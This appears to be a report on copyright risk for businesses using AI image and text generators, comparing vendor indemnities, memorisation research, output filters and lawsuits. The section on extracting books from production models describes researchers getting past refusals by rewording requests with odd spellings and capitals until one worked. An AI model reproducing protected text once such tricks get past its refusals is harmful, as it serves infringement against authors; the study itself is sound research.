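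Firefly began in 2023 with only Adobe's models, and Adobe added partner models from other companies over 2024 and 2025 (Moltenbrey 2026, *Firefly has evolved*). By September 2026 the choices included OpenAI's newest image models (Stan 2026, *OpenAI's image models are now inside Adobe's Firefly*). Adobe (2026) now advertises "top industry AI models" alongside its own tools. This hints that Firefly's licensed models don't meet every customer need, since Adobe would otherwise have had less reason to offer its competitors' models.

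Quality may not be the only reason Adobe offers other companies' models in Firefly. Customers may want a particular style or a single subscription, and Stan calls the arrangement a deliberate strategy rather than a concession. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how much Firefly work runs on Adobe's own models. OpenAI reports that users make more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and its image service for developers, but many of them are consumers who don't need a commercially safe model.

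Some customers may no longer choose the model themselves. In November 2026 Adobe let Firefly's AI agent select a model for each job from a range that includes models from Google, OpenAI and Kling (Constantin 2026, *Adobe Firefly agent now plans the work and picks the AI model*). The agent shows its plan before it starts, so customers can check which model it has picked.

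## What does an indemnity cover, and what does it leave with the customer?

A company that uses Firefly may have one of several indemnities from Adobe, or none, depending on the plan it bought and whose model produced the picture. When Firefly's agent picks the model, that choice can change the company's legal protection.

Suppose a retailer asks an image generator for a watercolour of a child hugging a teddy bear on a beach. The retailer crops the picture, adds the slogan "Summer starts here" and runs the result as an advertisement. An illustrator sues for copyright infringement because the picture closely resembles one of her book covers. A toy maker sues for trademark infringement, arguing that the bear looks like its best-known toy and that shoppers will think the company sponsored the advertisement.

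### Who has protection, and for which pictures

Large organisations can buy an indemnity for Firefly under Adobe's product-specific licensing terms, the *PSLT* (2024). The indemnity applies only to purchases whose terms refer to it. It protects the customer and its affiliates, which are companies that control the customer, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. An advertising agency isn't normally an affiliate of its clients, so if an agency held the Firefly plan and made the advertisement, Adobe would have no duty to defend the retailer. The retailer would have to rely on whatever the agency had promised.

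Adobe also limits which pictures its indemnity covers. As of October 2024, it listed five eligible Firefly tools, which generate an image from text, fill in part of a picture, extend its edges, remove objects or decorate lettering. It excluded beta features and anything made with another company's model. Someone on a qualifying plan also has to download or export the picture. If one employee generates an image and a colleague exports the finished project, Adobe counts the colleague as the exporter. The retailer could therefore be without cover if a freelancer exported its advertisement from an ordinary account.

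The indemnity also covers only claims made while the customer still has its licence. Copyright owners in the United States generally have three years to sue, so a retailer that cancelled Firefly could face a claim over an old advertisement and have no protection.

### Which claims and which rights

The Firefly indemnity covers claims that a picture "directly infringes" someone's patent, copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights. Publicity rights let people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Because of the word "directly", the indemnity doesn't cover claims that the customer helped someone else infringe, for instance by encouraging independent franchisees to copy a picture. The illustrator and the toy maker both accuse the retailer of infringing directly, so at this stage Adobe's indemnity appears to cover both lawsuits.

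Whether Adobe would cover a training claim is less clear. The Firefly indemnity covers output, so the customer would have to rely on an older promise in Adobe's *General Terms* (2024), the company's main contract with large customers. In it, Adobe agrees to defend customers if its software directly infringes a patent, copyright or trademark. An artist might argue that the model itself contains copies of her work, but Adobe could dispute whether that is a claim about the software. Adobe has since updated the general terms, effective October 2025 according to its *Enterprise Licensing Overview*, so customers may be under different wording.

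### What the exclusions take back

Adobe lists seven exclusions for Firefly, and three of them affect almost any advertisement. Adobe won't pay "to the extent" that a claim arises from modifying the picture, from combining it with other material, or from the context in which the customer uses it. The retailer has done all three by cropping the picture, adding a slogan and using it to sell things. The exclusion for modification also covers changes made with Adobe's own products, including Photoshop, which has Firefly built in.

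Much depends on the words "to the extent". The retailer would argue that the illustrator objects to the drawing, which Firefly produced before anyone changed it, so her claim doesn't arise from the crop or the slogan. Adobe could reply that she is suing over the advertisement, which is a modified picture combined with other content. The retailer seems to have the better argument, because Adobe's reading would leave the indemnity covering very little, and courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it.

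Adobe could find some support in its other clauses, though. Its 2024 general terms exclude a combination of its software with something else only if the software "would not be infringing without this combination". The Firefly terms similarly exclude pictures that a customer uploads only if the upload alone would have caused the claim. The exclusions for modifying or combining output have no such test, and Adobe's lawyers could argue that the omission was deliberate.

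The exclusion for context is a bigger problem with the toy maker's claim. A trademark owner generally has to show that the defendant's use is likely to confuse buyers about who made or sponsored something. That depends heavily on the surrounding advertisement, since a picture of a bear stored on someone's computer doesn't mislead any shoppers. Publicity claims raise the same difficulty, because they usually concern the use of someone's face to sell a product. Adobe's indemnity covers trademark and publicity claims, but the exclusion could remove most of them.

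Adobe also excludes uses that violate its agreement with the customer. Its licensing terms for generative features forbid customers to create or share content that "violates the rights of others" (Adobe, 2026). Read literally, any picture that infringes a copyright breaks that rule, so the exclusion could remove the protection the indemnity promises. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* raise the same problem because they exclude claims to the extent that they arise from a customer's "violations of law". A court would probably reject a reading that made the promise worthless, but a vendor could still use the wording in a negotiation. Anthropic's contract also provides that neither party counts as the drafter, so customers may not be able to rely on courts reading unclear wording in their favour.

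### Who runs the defence, and what the vendor pays

To use the indemnity under Adobe's 2024 general terms, the retailer must notify Adobe promptly, help when asked, and give Adobe exclusive control of the case, including the power to settle it. The retailer must also avoid admissions or statements about the claim unless Adobe consents in writing. If it apologised to the illustrator on social media on the day she complained, it could put its protection at risk.

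OpenAI and Anthropic give customers more say over settlements. Under a May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI needed the customer's consent to any settlement that would make the customer liable, take away any of its rights or require an admission from it. Anthropic's customers may reject a settlement that requires them to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation, as long as the refusal is reasonable.

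Adobe pays the damages a court finally awards, or a settlement it has agreed to in writing. It doesn't pay for the retailer's own losses, because the general terms exclude lost profits, lost revenue and damage to reputation, and make the indemnity the customer's only remedy. The retailer would therefore pay to take down its posters and reprint its catalogue.

Adobe can also tell a customer to stop using a picture, and it won't pay for claims that arise from use after that. The customer stays protected for earlier use, but Adobe can limit what it pays by making the customer abandon a campaign. Google doesn't protect customers who keep using output after a rights holder notifies them of an infringement claim, according to the copy of its clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, a collection of contract wording. A retailer that received such a notice would have to withdraw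 its advertisement because of an accusation that might be wrong, or continue without cover.

### The liability cap

Adobe's 2024 general terms limit most liability to the fees payable over 12 months. The limit for indemnities is higher, at $3 million or twice the fees payable under the customer's order, whichever is greater, and few disputes over a single picture would reach it.

Customers on some smaller plans have much less protection. Adobe (2026) has separate terms, effective 23 April, for Creative Cloud Pro Plus and Edition 4 when those team and enterprise plans include the indemnity. The terms cover copyright, trademark, publicity and privacy claims, but they cap Adobe's total liability at $10,000 per picture or per claim, and Adobe counts related claims as one.

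Suppose a court awards the illustrator $20,000, which is within the ordinary range for one work, and the defence costs $60,000. A customer under the 2024 general terms could have Adobe pay all $80,000. A customer on a Creative Cloud plan would get $10,000 and bear the remaining $70,000, if the cap includes legal fees, as the phrase "total maximum aggregate liability" suggests. The toy maker is suing over the same picture, so Adobe could argue that the $10,000 has to cover both cases. That is much less than the "full indemnification" an Adobe executive described in 2023.

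### Adobe's promise for other companies' models

Adobe has also begun to indemnify customers for output from some models that it didn't train. Adobe's *PSLT* (2026) contains the terms for partner models, and its *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026), effective 8 May, lists the covered models, which are Google's and OpenAI's image and video models, excluding previews and other early releases. Kling's models weren't on that list, although Firefly's agent can now select them.

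The partner-model terms are narrower than the Firefly terms in most respects:

| | Firefly (2024 terms) | Partner models (2026 terms) |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer must face | A claim, complaint or legal proceeding | A formal case filed before a court or government tribunal |
| Rights covered | Patent, copyright, trademark, publicity, privacy | Patent, copyright, moral rights and similar rights, trade secrets |
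| Altered pictures | Excluded to the extent that the claim arises from the alteration | Adobe covers only claims over unmodified output |
| Customer's input | Excluded only if it isn't text and would have caused the claim on its own | Excluded to the extent that the claim arises from any input, including text |
| Output the customer should have known was likely to infringe | No separate exclusion | Excluded |

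(Moral rights are an author's rights to receive credit and to object to distortions of a work.)

Copyright disputes often start with a letter demanding money. Under the partner-model terms, a customer who pays a $2,000 demand to avoid a lawsuit can't recover it from Adobe, because nobody has filed a case. If the retailer's employee had typed the name of the toy, Adobe could also use the wording on input to argue that the claim arose from the prompt.

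The "should have known" exclusion gives customers the least protection when output resembles the most recognisable works. An employee could easily fail to notice that a watercolour resembles an obscure book cover, but would find it harder to claim they hadn't recognised a world-famous bear. Adobe also excludes trademark claims over the use of output in trade, as in advertising.

Several of these exclusions also appear in the promises that Google and OpenAI make to their own customers, so Adobe may have modelled its terms on them. But Adobe (2025) used almost the same exclusions for generative features in Experience Cloud, its marketing software, so the wording isn't unique to partner models. Firefly's terms are unusual among Adobe's products.

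### How the other vendors compare

The other large vendors cover fewer kinds of right than Adobe does for Firefly, but at least two of them don't cap what they pay:

| Vendor | What it promises to cover | Notable exclusions | Does the liability cap apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Intellectual property claims over output | Trademark claims over use in trade; customers who haven't taken the required precautions | Depends on the customer's main agreement |
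| Google | Intellectual property claims over output and over Google's use of training data | Trademark claims over use in trade; use after a rights holder's notice; free and pre-release services | Depends on the customer's main cloud agreement |
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over its services and their output | Modified output; trademark claims over use in trade; output the customer should have known was likely to infringe | No, under the May 2025 agreement |
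| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims over paid use, training data and output | Claims arising from modification or combination; trademark claims over use in trade; use the customer should have known was infringing | No |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Microsoft requires the most from customers who build their own services. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* applies to Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and to other products whose safety settings the customer can change. The customer has to include a standing instruction that directs the model to avoid copyright infringement. It also has to test for output that reproduces other people's content, deal with any significant problems, and keep a report to give Microsoft if someone sues.

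Azure services that generate text or code must also run filters that look for protected material, but Microsoft sets no additional requirements for image generators. Companies that use a Copilot assistant with fixed safety systems don't need to do any of this, but the commitment covers only paid versions and excludes trademark claims over use in trade. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a logo that Copilot designs to be original but that happens to resemble a registered one. The customer would have to deal with that claim alone.

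Google's output indemnity covers only paid use of the services on its list, so a customer running on free credits has no cover. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes another term that excludes products Google hasn't yet generally released. A marketing team that tries a new model in its first weeks could therefore have no protection.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, limit the output indemnity to developers and "Enterprise" customers. "Enterprise" includes users of the education and healthcare products but not of ChatGPT Business. The indemnity also excludes beta features and a tool that creates synthetic voices from text. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised not to weaken the output indemnity materially without the customer's written consent. A newer version of that agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026),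 which tracks changes to companies' terms.

OpenAI's indemnity "does not apply where" the customer has modified or transformed the output, even if the change is unrelated to the claim. Adobe's indemnity for Firefly and Anthropic's indemnity exclude only claims that arise from the change. An OpenAI customer may therefore go from unlimited protection to none by cropping a picture before publishing it.

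Customers who use open-weight models usually get no such promise. An open-weight developer publishes the model's parameters so that others can run it themselves, often without paying. Meta's licence for Llama 4 supplies the model "as is" and requires users to indemnify Meta against other people's claims over their use of it, as most vendors' terms did in early 2023. Microsoft sells Llama models through its cloud, and its *Model specific terms* pass on additional conditions that Meta can enforce, including a restriction on companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A customer who wants an indemnity for a Llama model would have to get it from the cloud provider or another seller.

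### The retailer's two lawsuits

These predictions are based on the contracts' wording, which a court could read differently. They assume that the retailer was a paying customer on a covered plan, that it left all filters on, and that the vendor's product generated the picture.

| Contract | Illustrator's copyright claim | Toy maker's trademark claim |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly, 2024 enterprise terms | Probably pays, up to the high cap | Probably doesn't pay, because of context |
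| Adobe Firefly, Creative Cloud plans | Probably pays, up to $10,000 | Probably doesn't pay, because of context |
| Adobe partner models | Probably doesn't pay, because of the crop and slogan | Doesn't pay |
| Microsoft | May pay, if the retailer met its conditions | Doesn't pay |
| Google | Uncertain because of the changes; doesn't pay for use after her notice | Doesn't pay |
| OpenAI | Probably doesn't pay, because of the crop | Doesn't pay |
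| Anthropic | Probably pays, without a cap | Doesn't pay |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

For the illustrator's claim, the vendors' terms differ mainly in how they treat the crop. Her complaint is not about the crop, so a contract that bases coverage on what caused the claim should still protect the retailer. Under the partner-model terms, the retailer would have to argue that she is suing over the original, unmodified picture. A court might accept that, but Adobe could also cite the slogan, because its terms separately exclude combinations.

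The claim could fail under several contracts if the book cover was famous, because the retailer's staff should then have recognised it. Firefly's terms have no such exclusion, but staff who tried to copy the cover would still breach the Creative Cloud terms, which forbid input intended to produce something substantially similar to another person's copyrighted work.

The retailer would probably have to cover the toy maker's trademark claim itself under every contract. Most vendors exclude trademark claims over use in trade, and Adobe's Firefly terms likely exclude them too, through the exclusion for context. The vendors have a reason for this, since they can't see what slogan the customer will add or what product it will sell. But businesses usually generate advertising pictures to use them in trade, so the exclusion applies to the ordinary use of the image generator.

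The toy maker might do better by also claiming copyright in the bear's design. Vendors would then have to treat that claim much like the illustrator's. The retailer could end up with a vendor's lawyers defending the copyright claim while it paid its own lawyers to defend the trademark claim in the same lawsuit.

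## Does licensed training data stop a model from producing infringing work?

The case for licensed data rests on the rule that similarity alone isn't copyright infringement. Two artists who independently draw the same scene don't infringe each other's copyrights. A plaintiff usually proves copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable chance to see it, and that the result is substantially similar. If a developer never trained its model on an illustrator's book cover, the model can't have copied the cover from its training data.

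*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, the CommonCanvas dissertation, treats this last step as true by definition. It also warns that a model trained only on licensed or public-domain data can still produce potentially infringing pictures. The legal argument also has a gap, because the defendant in an output claim may be the retailer. If the employee who wrote the prompt had seen the book cover, the illustrator could argue that the retailer had access to it, regardless of what the developer trained on.

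The strategy's value depends on how often models copy their training data and how often infringing output has some other cause.

### What image models memorise

Researchers usually measure memorisation by extraction, which means prompting a model and checking whether its output matches something in the training data. The best-known experiment on images is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures from the web. The study used the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each. A model that invents a picture gives a different result each time, so the study flagged a caption for possible memorisation if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical.

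"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" confirmed 94 training images that the model had reproduced almost exactly among 175 million generated pictures. Inspection by eye raised the total to 109. That is a very low rate, especially since the search concentrated on the training images most likely to be reproduced.

Three things raise the rate:

- **Duplicates.** Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, although the search was biased towards such images. Web collections contain many duplicates. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion images behind the first Stable Diffusion were near-duplicates.
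- **Model size.** Google's Imagen had 2 billion parameters to Stable Diffusion's 890 million, and it reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated images. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its data. The same method found none in Stable Diffusion after 10,000 attempts.
- **Training length.** Imagen's developers trained it for more steps on a smaller dataset, which Nasr and colleagues think also contributed.

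A licensed collection is usually smaller than a web collection, and a developer may make up for that by training on the same text repeatedly, as the Comma team did with some of its openly licensed text. A model trained on licensed data might therefore memorise more of its training text than a web-trained model would.

A licence that covers training doesn't always cover the copies a model generates. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" includes an extracted portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. The portrait's Creative Commons licence allows copying but requires credit, and the generated copy included none.

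The results for Comma are more reassuring, at least for text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three language models, including Comma, against everything in their training data. The longest matching passage averaged 25 to 32 tokens, depending on the model and the collection, when the prompt was the opening of a training document, and 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an ordinary sentence.

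The models repeated about as much training text with no prompt as when given the opening of a document, but most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates. The prompts were test sentences rather than real users' requests, but the results suggest that a customer who isn't trying to extract training text will rarely get a long copied passage.

### Books in language models

Models can copy much longer passages from famous books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least one in a thousand.

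Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much more of some. About 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book was in passages that the model would complete correctly at least half the time, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author sued Meta. Researchers got the model to produce nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. Such cases are hidden in the model's average, which was about 0.6% of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books.

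Ordinary users mostly use language models through commercial services with safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these services in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation and kept asking for more. Two services refused at first, so the team varied the instruction with odd spellings and capitals until one version worked.

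| Service | Altered instructions needed | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between services, so the table isn't a ranking. Most of the team's attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Vendors have since released newer models, but the experiment shows that web-trained models could store entire books even when their developers tried to prevent copying.

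A later result is less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gave three models extra training on novels, tested them on 81 other books, and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this measure counts any match of five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that could give away the wording. Cooper accepts that some matches, hundreds of words long, are genuine. Cooper has a rival method, having co-written both of the other book studies, but the five-word threshold is in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*'s own definition.

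The most useful results for licensed data come from Cooper and colleagues' tests of models on books they had not trained on. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced none of the distinctive text of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it completed four passages of widely quoted material, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Llama models tested on books from 2025, after their training ended, reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations.

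This is good evidence for the basic argument. If a book is missing from the training data, long stretches of it don't appear in the output. But the quotations show that a model can still learn part of a work from other documents that quote it, and the same can happen with a licensed collection.

### Characters, logos and faces

Copyrighted characters are harder to keep out of a model's output than books, because copyright in a character such as Mickey Mouse covers him in any pose. A picture can therefore infringe without matching any single training image.

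A customer can also get a character without asking for it. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 popular characters on several web-trained generators. One generator drew about 60% of the characters recognisably when the prompt named them, and about 48% when the prompt gave a 60-word description without the name. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario consistently. Another AI model judged the pictures and agreed with people about 82% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

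Copyrighted characters can also enter licensed collections through photographs of toys, costumes and murals, or through AI-generated stock images. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) points out more generally that a model can learn to copy a work from licensed material derived from that work.

The two available tests of the openly licensed CommonCanvas models gave different results. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Stable Diffusion 2 responded to the prompt "an image of Elsa from Frozen" with a figure that strongly resembled the Disney character, and CommonCanvas did not. But in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026), a large CommonCanvas model drew Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The age of the training photographs may explain the difference. Most were about a decade old, and *Frozen*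 came out in late 2013, so they would have included few pictures of Elsa dolls and many of the older characters.

There is little evidence about Firefly. According to Analytics India Magazine, a researcher tried eight prompts on Midjourney and on Firefly's beta version, and Firefly did not reproduce Deadpool, Super Mario or Pikachu. A journalist at GZERO Media asked Firefly's video model for Mickey Mouse on a bicycle and didn't get a recognisable Mickey. A request for Donald Trump produced a different man, which the journalist attributed to content rules.

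These trials are too small to give a failure rate, and they can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the filters. Firefly seems to use filters. When Preston Page (2025) complained on Adobe's user forum about Firefly's logos, a volunteer expert replied that Firefly would probably ignore a reference to a "Nikon camera" or return an error.

No published study seems to compare Firefly or Getty's generator with web-trained models under controlled conditions. In the closest test, which Sony AI ran in March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues sent 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos to 14 models from companies including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Runway, but not Adobe or Getty (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). All 14 readily produced recognisable protected material. Sony has an interest in the subject because it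 owns many characters, but the team published the structure of its prompts and its scoring method. Running the same prompts on Firefly, with its filters on and off, would largely answer the question, although only Adobe could turn the filters off.

Trademark and likeness claims depend even less on the training data, because a trademark owner has to show likely confusion, not copying. Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognisable picture of him that wasn't a near-copy of any training image. They didn't count this as memorisation, but an advertiser who used the picture could still face a claim over his likeness. A licensed model trained on properly released photographs would create the same problem if it produced a convincing likeness.

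Customers can also bring in protected work themselves, by describing it closely or uploading it as a reference, and no choice of training data can prevent that.

### Can anyone prove that a model won't copy?

Some computer scientists have tried to turn the idea of independent creation into a mathematical guarantee. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a standard called near access-freeness. For each protected work, imagine a "safe" model trained without that work or anything that draws on it. The real model meets the standard if, for every prompt, its output probabilities stay within *k* bits of the safe model's. With the stricter of the two distance measures they propose, this gives:

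chance that the real model copies the work ≤ 2^*k* × chance that the safe model produces something similar

If the safe model would produce something like the book cover once in a trillion attempts and *k* is 10, the real model's chance is at most 1,024 times as high, or about one in a billion.

Their main method splits the training data in two, with all copies of any protected work in the same half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, scaled up so that they add to one. Only one model can have memorised the cover, so the other model's low probability should make the combined model unlikely to produce it.

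In these terms, a licensed model that has never had contact with a work is its own safe model, and *k* is zero. But the bound only compares the two models. If the safe model would often draw Mickey Mouse because it was trained on licensed photographs of toys, a *k* of zero offers no protection. It also offers none when a user pastes the protected text into the prompt, though Vyas and colleagues don't consider that a flaw, since nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it. They also say their method doesn't deal with trademarks or privacy.

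Cohen raises more serious objections. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and each answer may leak up to *k* bits about the training data, so a user could reconstruct all of it with enough prompts. The combined model can also reproduce a work in response to a single prompt that contains only the work's unprotected ideas. Suppose someone asks for rhyming advice about setting out in life, and one of the two models always answers with Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The other gives a tiny probability to every possible text. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for everything except the book, so after scaling, the combined model returns the book every time.

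Cohen's example uses a deliberately bad training method that stores works in a lookup table. It proves that the standard allows verbatim copying, but it doesn't prove that normal models behave this way. The bound technically holds because it becomes meaningless when the two halves disagree so strongly.

Cohen reviews further objections, both legal and practical. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that it's no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that such standards are too strict about material anyone may use, such as facts and ideas, and too lenient about protected expression that recurs in many training items. Several critics doubt that anyone could sort a huge collection well enough to keep every copy of a work in the same half.

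Cohen's alternative borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a specification without seeing the original. Here, the clean room is a model trained without a particular work. A user is blameless if their chance of producing something similar to that work in the clean room is at most a small number, *β*. A training method passes if every blameless user's chance of copying in the real world is at most another small number, *κ*. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who deliberately describes Mickey Mouse in detail, because they would probably copy him in the clean room too.

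Cohen proves that a model can meet this standard under two conditions. The developer must train it with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single training item has much influence on the model. The dataset must also be "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given protected work. Leaving out a small extra term, the result is:

*κ* ≈ e^*ε* × *N* × *β*

Here *ε* measures how much influence one item can have, and *N* is the number of protected works the dataset draws on. With *ε* at 5 and *N* at 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million. To keep the real-world risk below one in ten, a user's clean-room risk would have to be below about three in a billion. (Cohen's example gives about one in a million, which seems to leave out the e^*ε* factor of 148.) Cohen guesses that a careful person could keep their clean-room risk between one in a million and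 one in a billion, but concedes that nobody can check this.

A licensed dataset isn't necessarily golden. A thousand licensed photographs of the same toy, for example, would break the rule. Cohen thinks golden datasets of tens of thousands of items are feasible, perhaps for adapting an existing model, but calls building one large enough to train a general model from scratch "hopeless". For comparison, Firefly Image Model 5 was trained on more than a billion images.

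Cohen also suggests a simpler indemnity, in which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in its training data. Experts could settle that by examining the data. The retailer then wouldn't have to argue about whether it had lost its protection by cropping the watercolour.

### What filters add

When someone uses the model, a filter can refuse or rewrite the prompt, tell the generator what to avoid, or scan the finished picture. He and colleagues tested two of these methods on the generator that drew about 30 of their 50 characters when prompted by name. Rewriting the prompts in more generic terms cut the number to 14. Adding a list of things to avoid, including the character's name and ten associated keywords, cut it to about four, and the pictures still matched the general request about as well as before. The same combination was less effective on a video model, where the number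 fell from 28 to 11.

These results depend on knowing in advance which character to avoid. That is realistic for Mario, but an obscure illustrator's book cover is unlikely to be on anyone's list. Filters in commercial products are also uneven. All 11 privately run models Hoag and colleagues tested refused some prompts, but refusal rates varied widely. Logos were the category that the 14 models refused least and produced most often.

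Determined users can get around filters, as the book experiments show. This may matter less to ordinary business customers than accidental copying does, since few of them will try thousands of misspelled instructions and vendors' indemnities generally exclude deliberate copying.

| Source of the problem | What licensed data does | What filters do |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of an obscure picture or text | Prevents it if no copy has slipped in | Little, unless the filter compares output with the training data |
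| Famous character | Reduces it, by an unknown amount | Can prevent most cases if the system recognises the character |
| Logo or celebrity's face | Helps only if the developer keeps them out | Can block known names and faces, but logos often get through |
| Work that the user describes or uploads | Nothing | Can block it if the system recognises it |

Licensed data would help the retailer most against the illustrator's claim, because filters are unlikely to recognise a work like her cover. A filter would protect the retailer better against the toy maker's claim, because the toy maker's bear is well known and may appear in many properly licensed photographs.

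Alkhatib and colleagues, writing about how to remove data from models, argue that a model's output should matter more than its training history. They would prefer a model that trained on someone's private data but has a certified limit on leaks to one that never trained on the data but might still reveal it. They want developers to give a statistical bound on how often a model produces unwanted material. This goes too far for copyright, because a certificate about outputs does nothing for artists who object to the training itself, and a test can only count infringements that the tester knows how to recognise. But customers would learn more about their own risk from a measured rate of infringing output than from a description of the training data.

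## Who has been sued, and what have the courts decided?

The best-documented copyright suits are against AI developers. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which tracks the litigation, had counted 90 US suits against AI companies by March 2026, up from 51 the previous September. The total includes cases that judges later combined and a few that plaintiffs dropped. It excludes suits against businesses that only use AI, so it doesn't show how the risk is divided between vendors and customers. Most of the defendants sell models trained on web data, but Adobe is also on the list.

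### Pirated books and the price of a settlement

Andrea Bartz, a thriller novelist, and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had built a library to train its Claude models, partly by buying and scanning printed books and partly by downloading millions of books from pirate websites. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use. He did not extend fair use to the pirated library, which Anthropic had allegedly kept as a permanent resource even for books it had decided not to train on, and he ordered a trial on that claim. These details come from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026).

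Alsup then let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in certain pirate collections, and that September Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered, at about $3,000 each. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) called it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case and reported that the judge rejected objections that it was too small. Statutory damages for the same number of books would have ranged from about $360 million at the ordinary minimum to $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement, so a trial would have been risky for both sides.

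Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought a copy of every book could train on them without a licence, so developers may have an alternative to licensing everything or copying freely from the web. But the settlement ended the case before an appeal court could review that reasoning. The settlement also did not involve Anthropic's indemnity for customers, because the authors sued Anthropic over its own conduct and no customer was a defendant.

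Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in the same California court. Thirteen authors had sued over Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models. Chhabria also ruled that the training was fair use. The authors had no evidence that Llama reproduced their writing or reduced their sales, and he thought the piracy made little difference without proven harm.

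Chhabria's reasoning was less favourable to developers than the result. Alsup had dismissed the idea that a flood of AI-written books could count as market harm, but Chhabria thought it could if authors proved it, so future plaintiffs know what evidence to collect. Cleary Gottlieb, which defends Meta in another copyright case, calls this theory of harm "possible". The law professor Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright Litigation Update*, reads the decision more strongly, to mean that training on copyrighted books without permission is unlawful in most cases and that Meta won because the authors' lawyers had not put the right evidence in the record.

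The authors asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, but at the end of July Contreras listed no appeal on fair use. The remaining dispute is over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file normally upload pieces of it to others. The authors say Meta distributed pirated books this way. Van der Sar explains Meta's reply in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*: uploading is an inherent part of the system and served a fair use. On October 19, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to identify everyone who decided to download two pirate collections, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of such data that it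 later deleted.

Publishers have since filed their own cases over books. Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette and others sued Meta in May 2026 and Google in July.

### Training a competitor

The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the developer, Ross Intelligence, whose product was not generative. Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which are free for anyone to use. To train it, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database.

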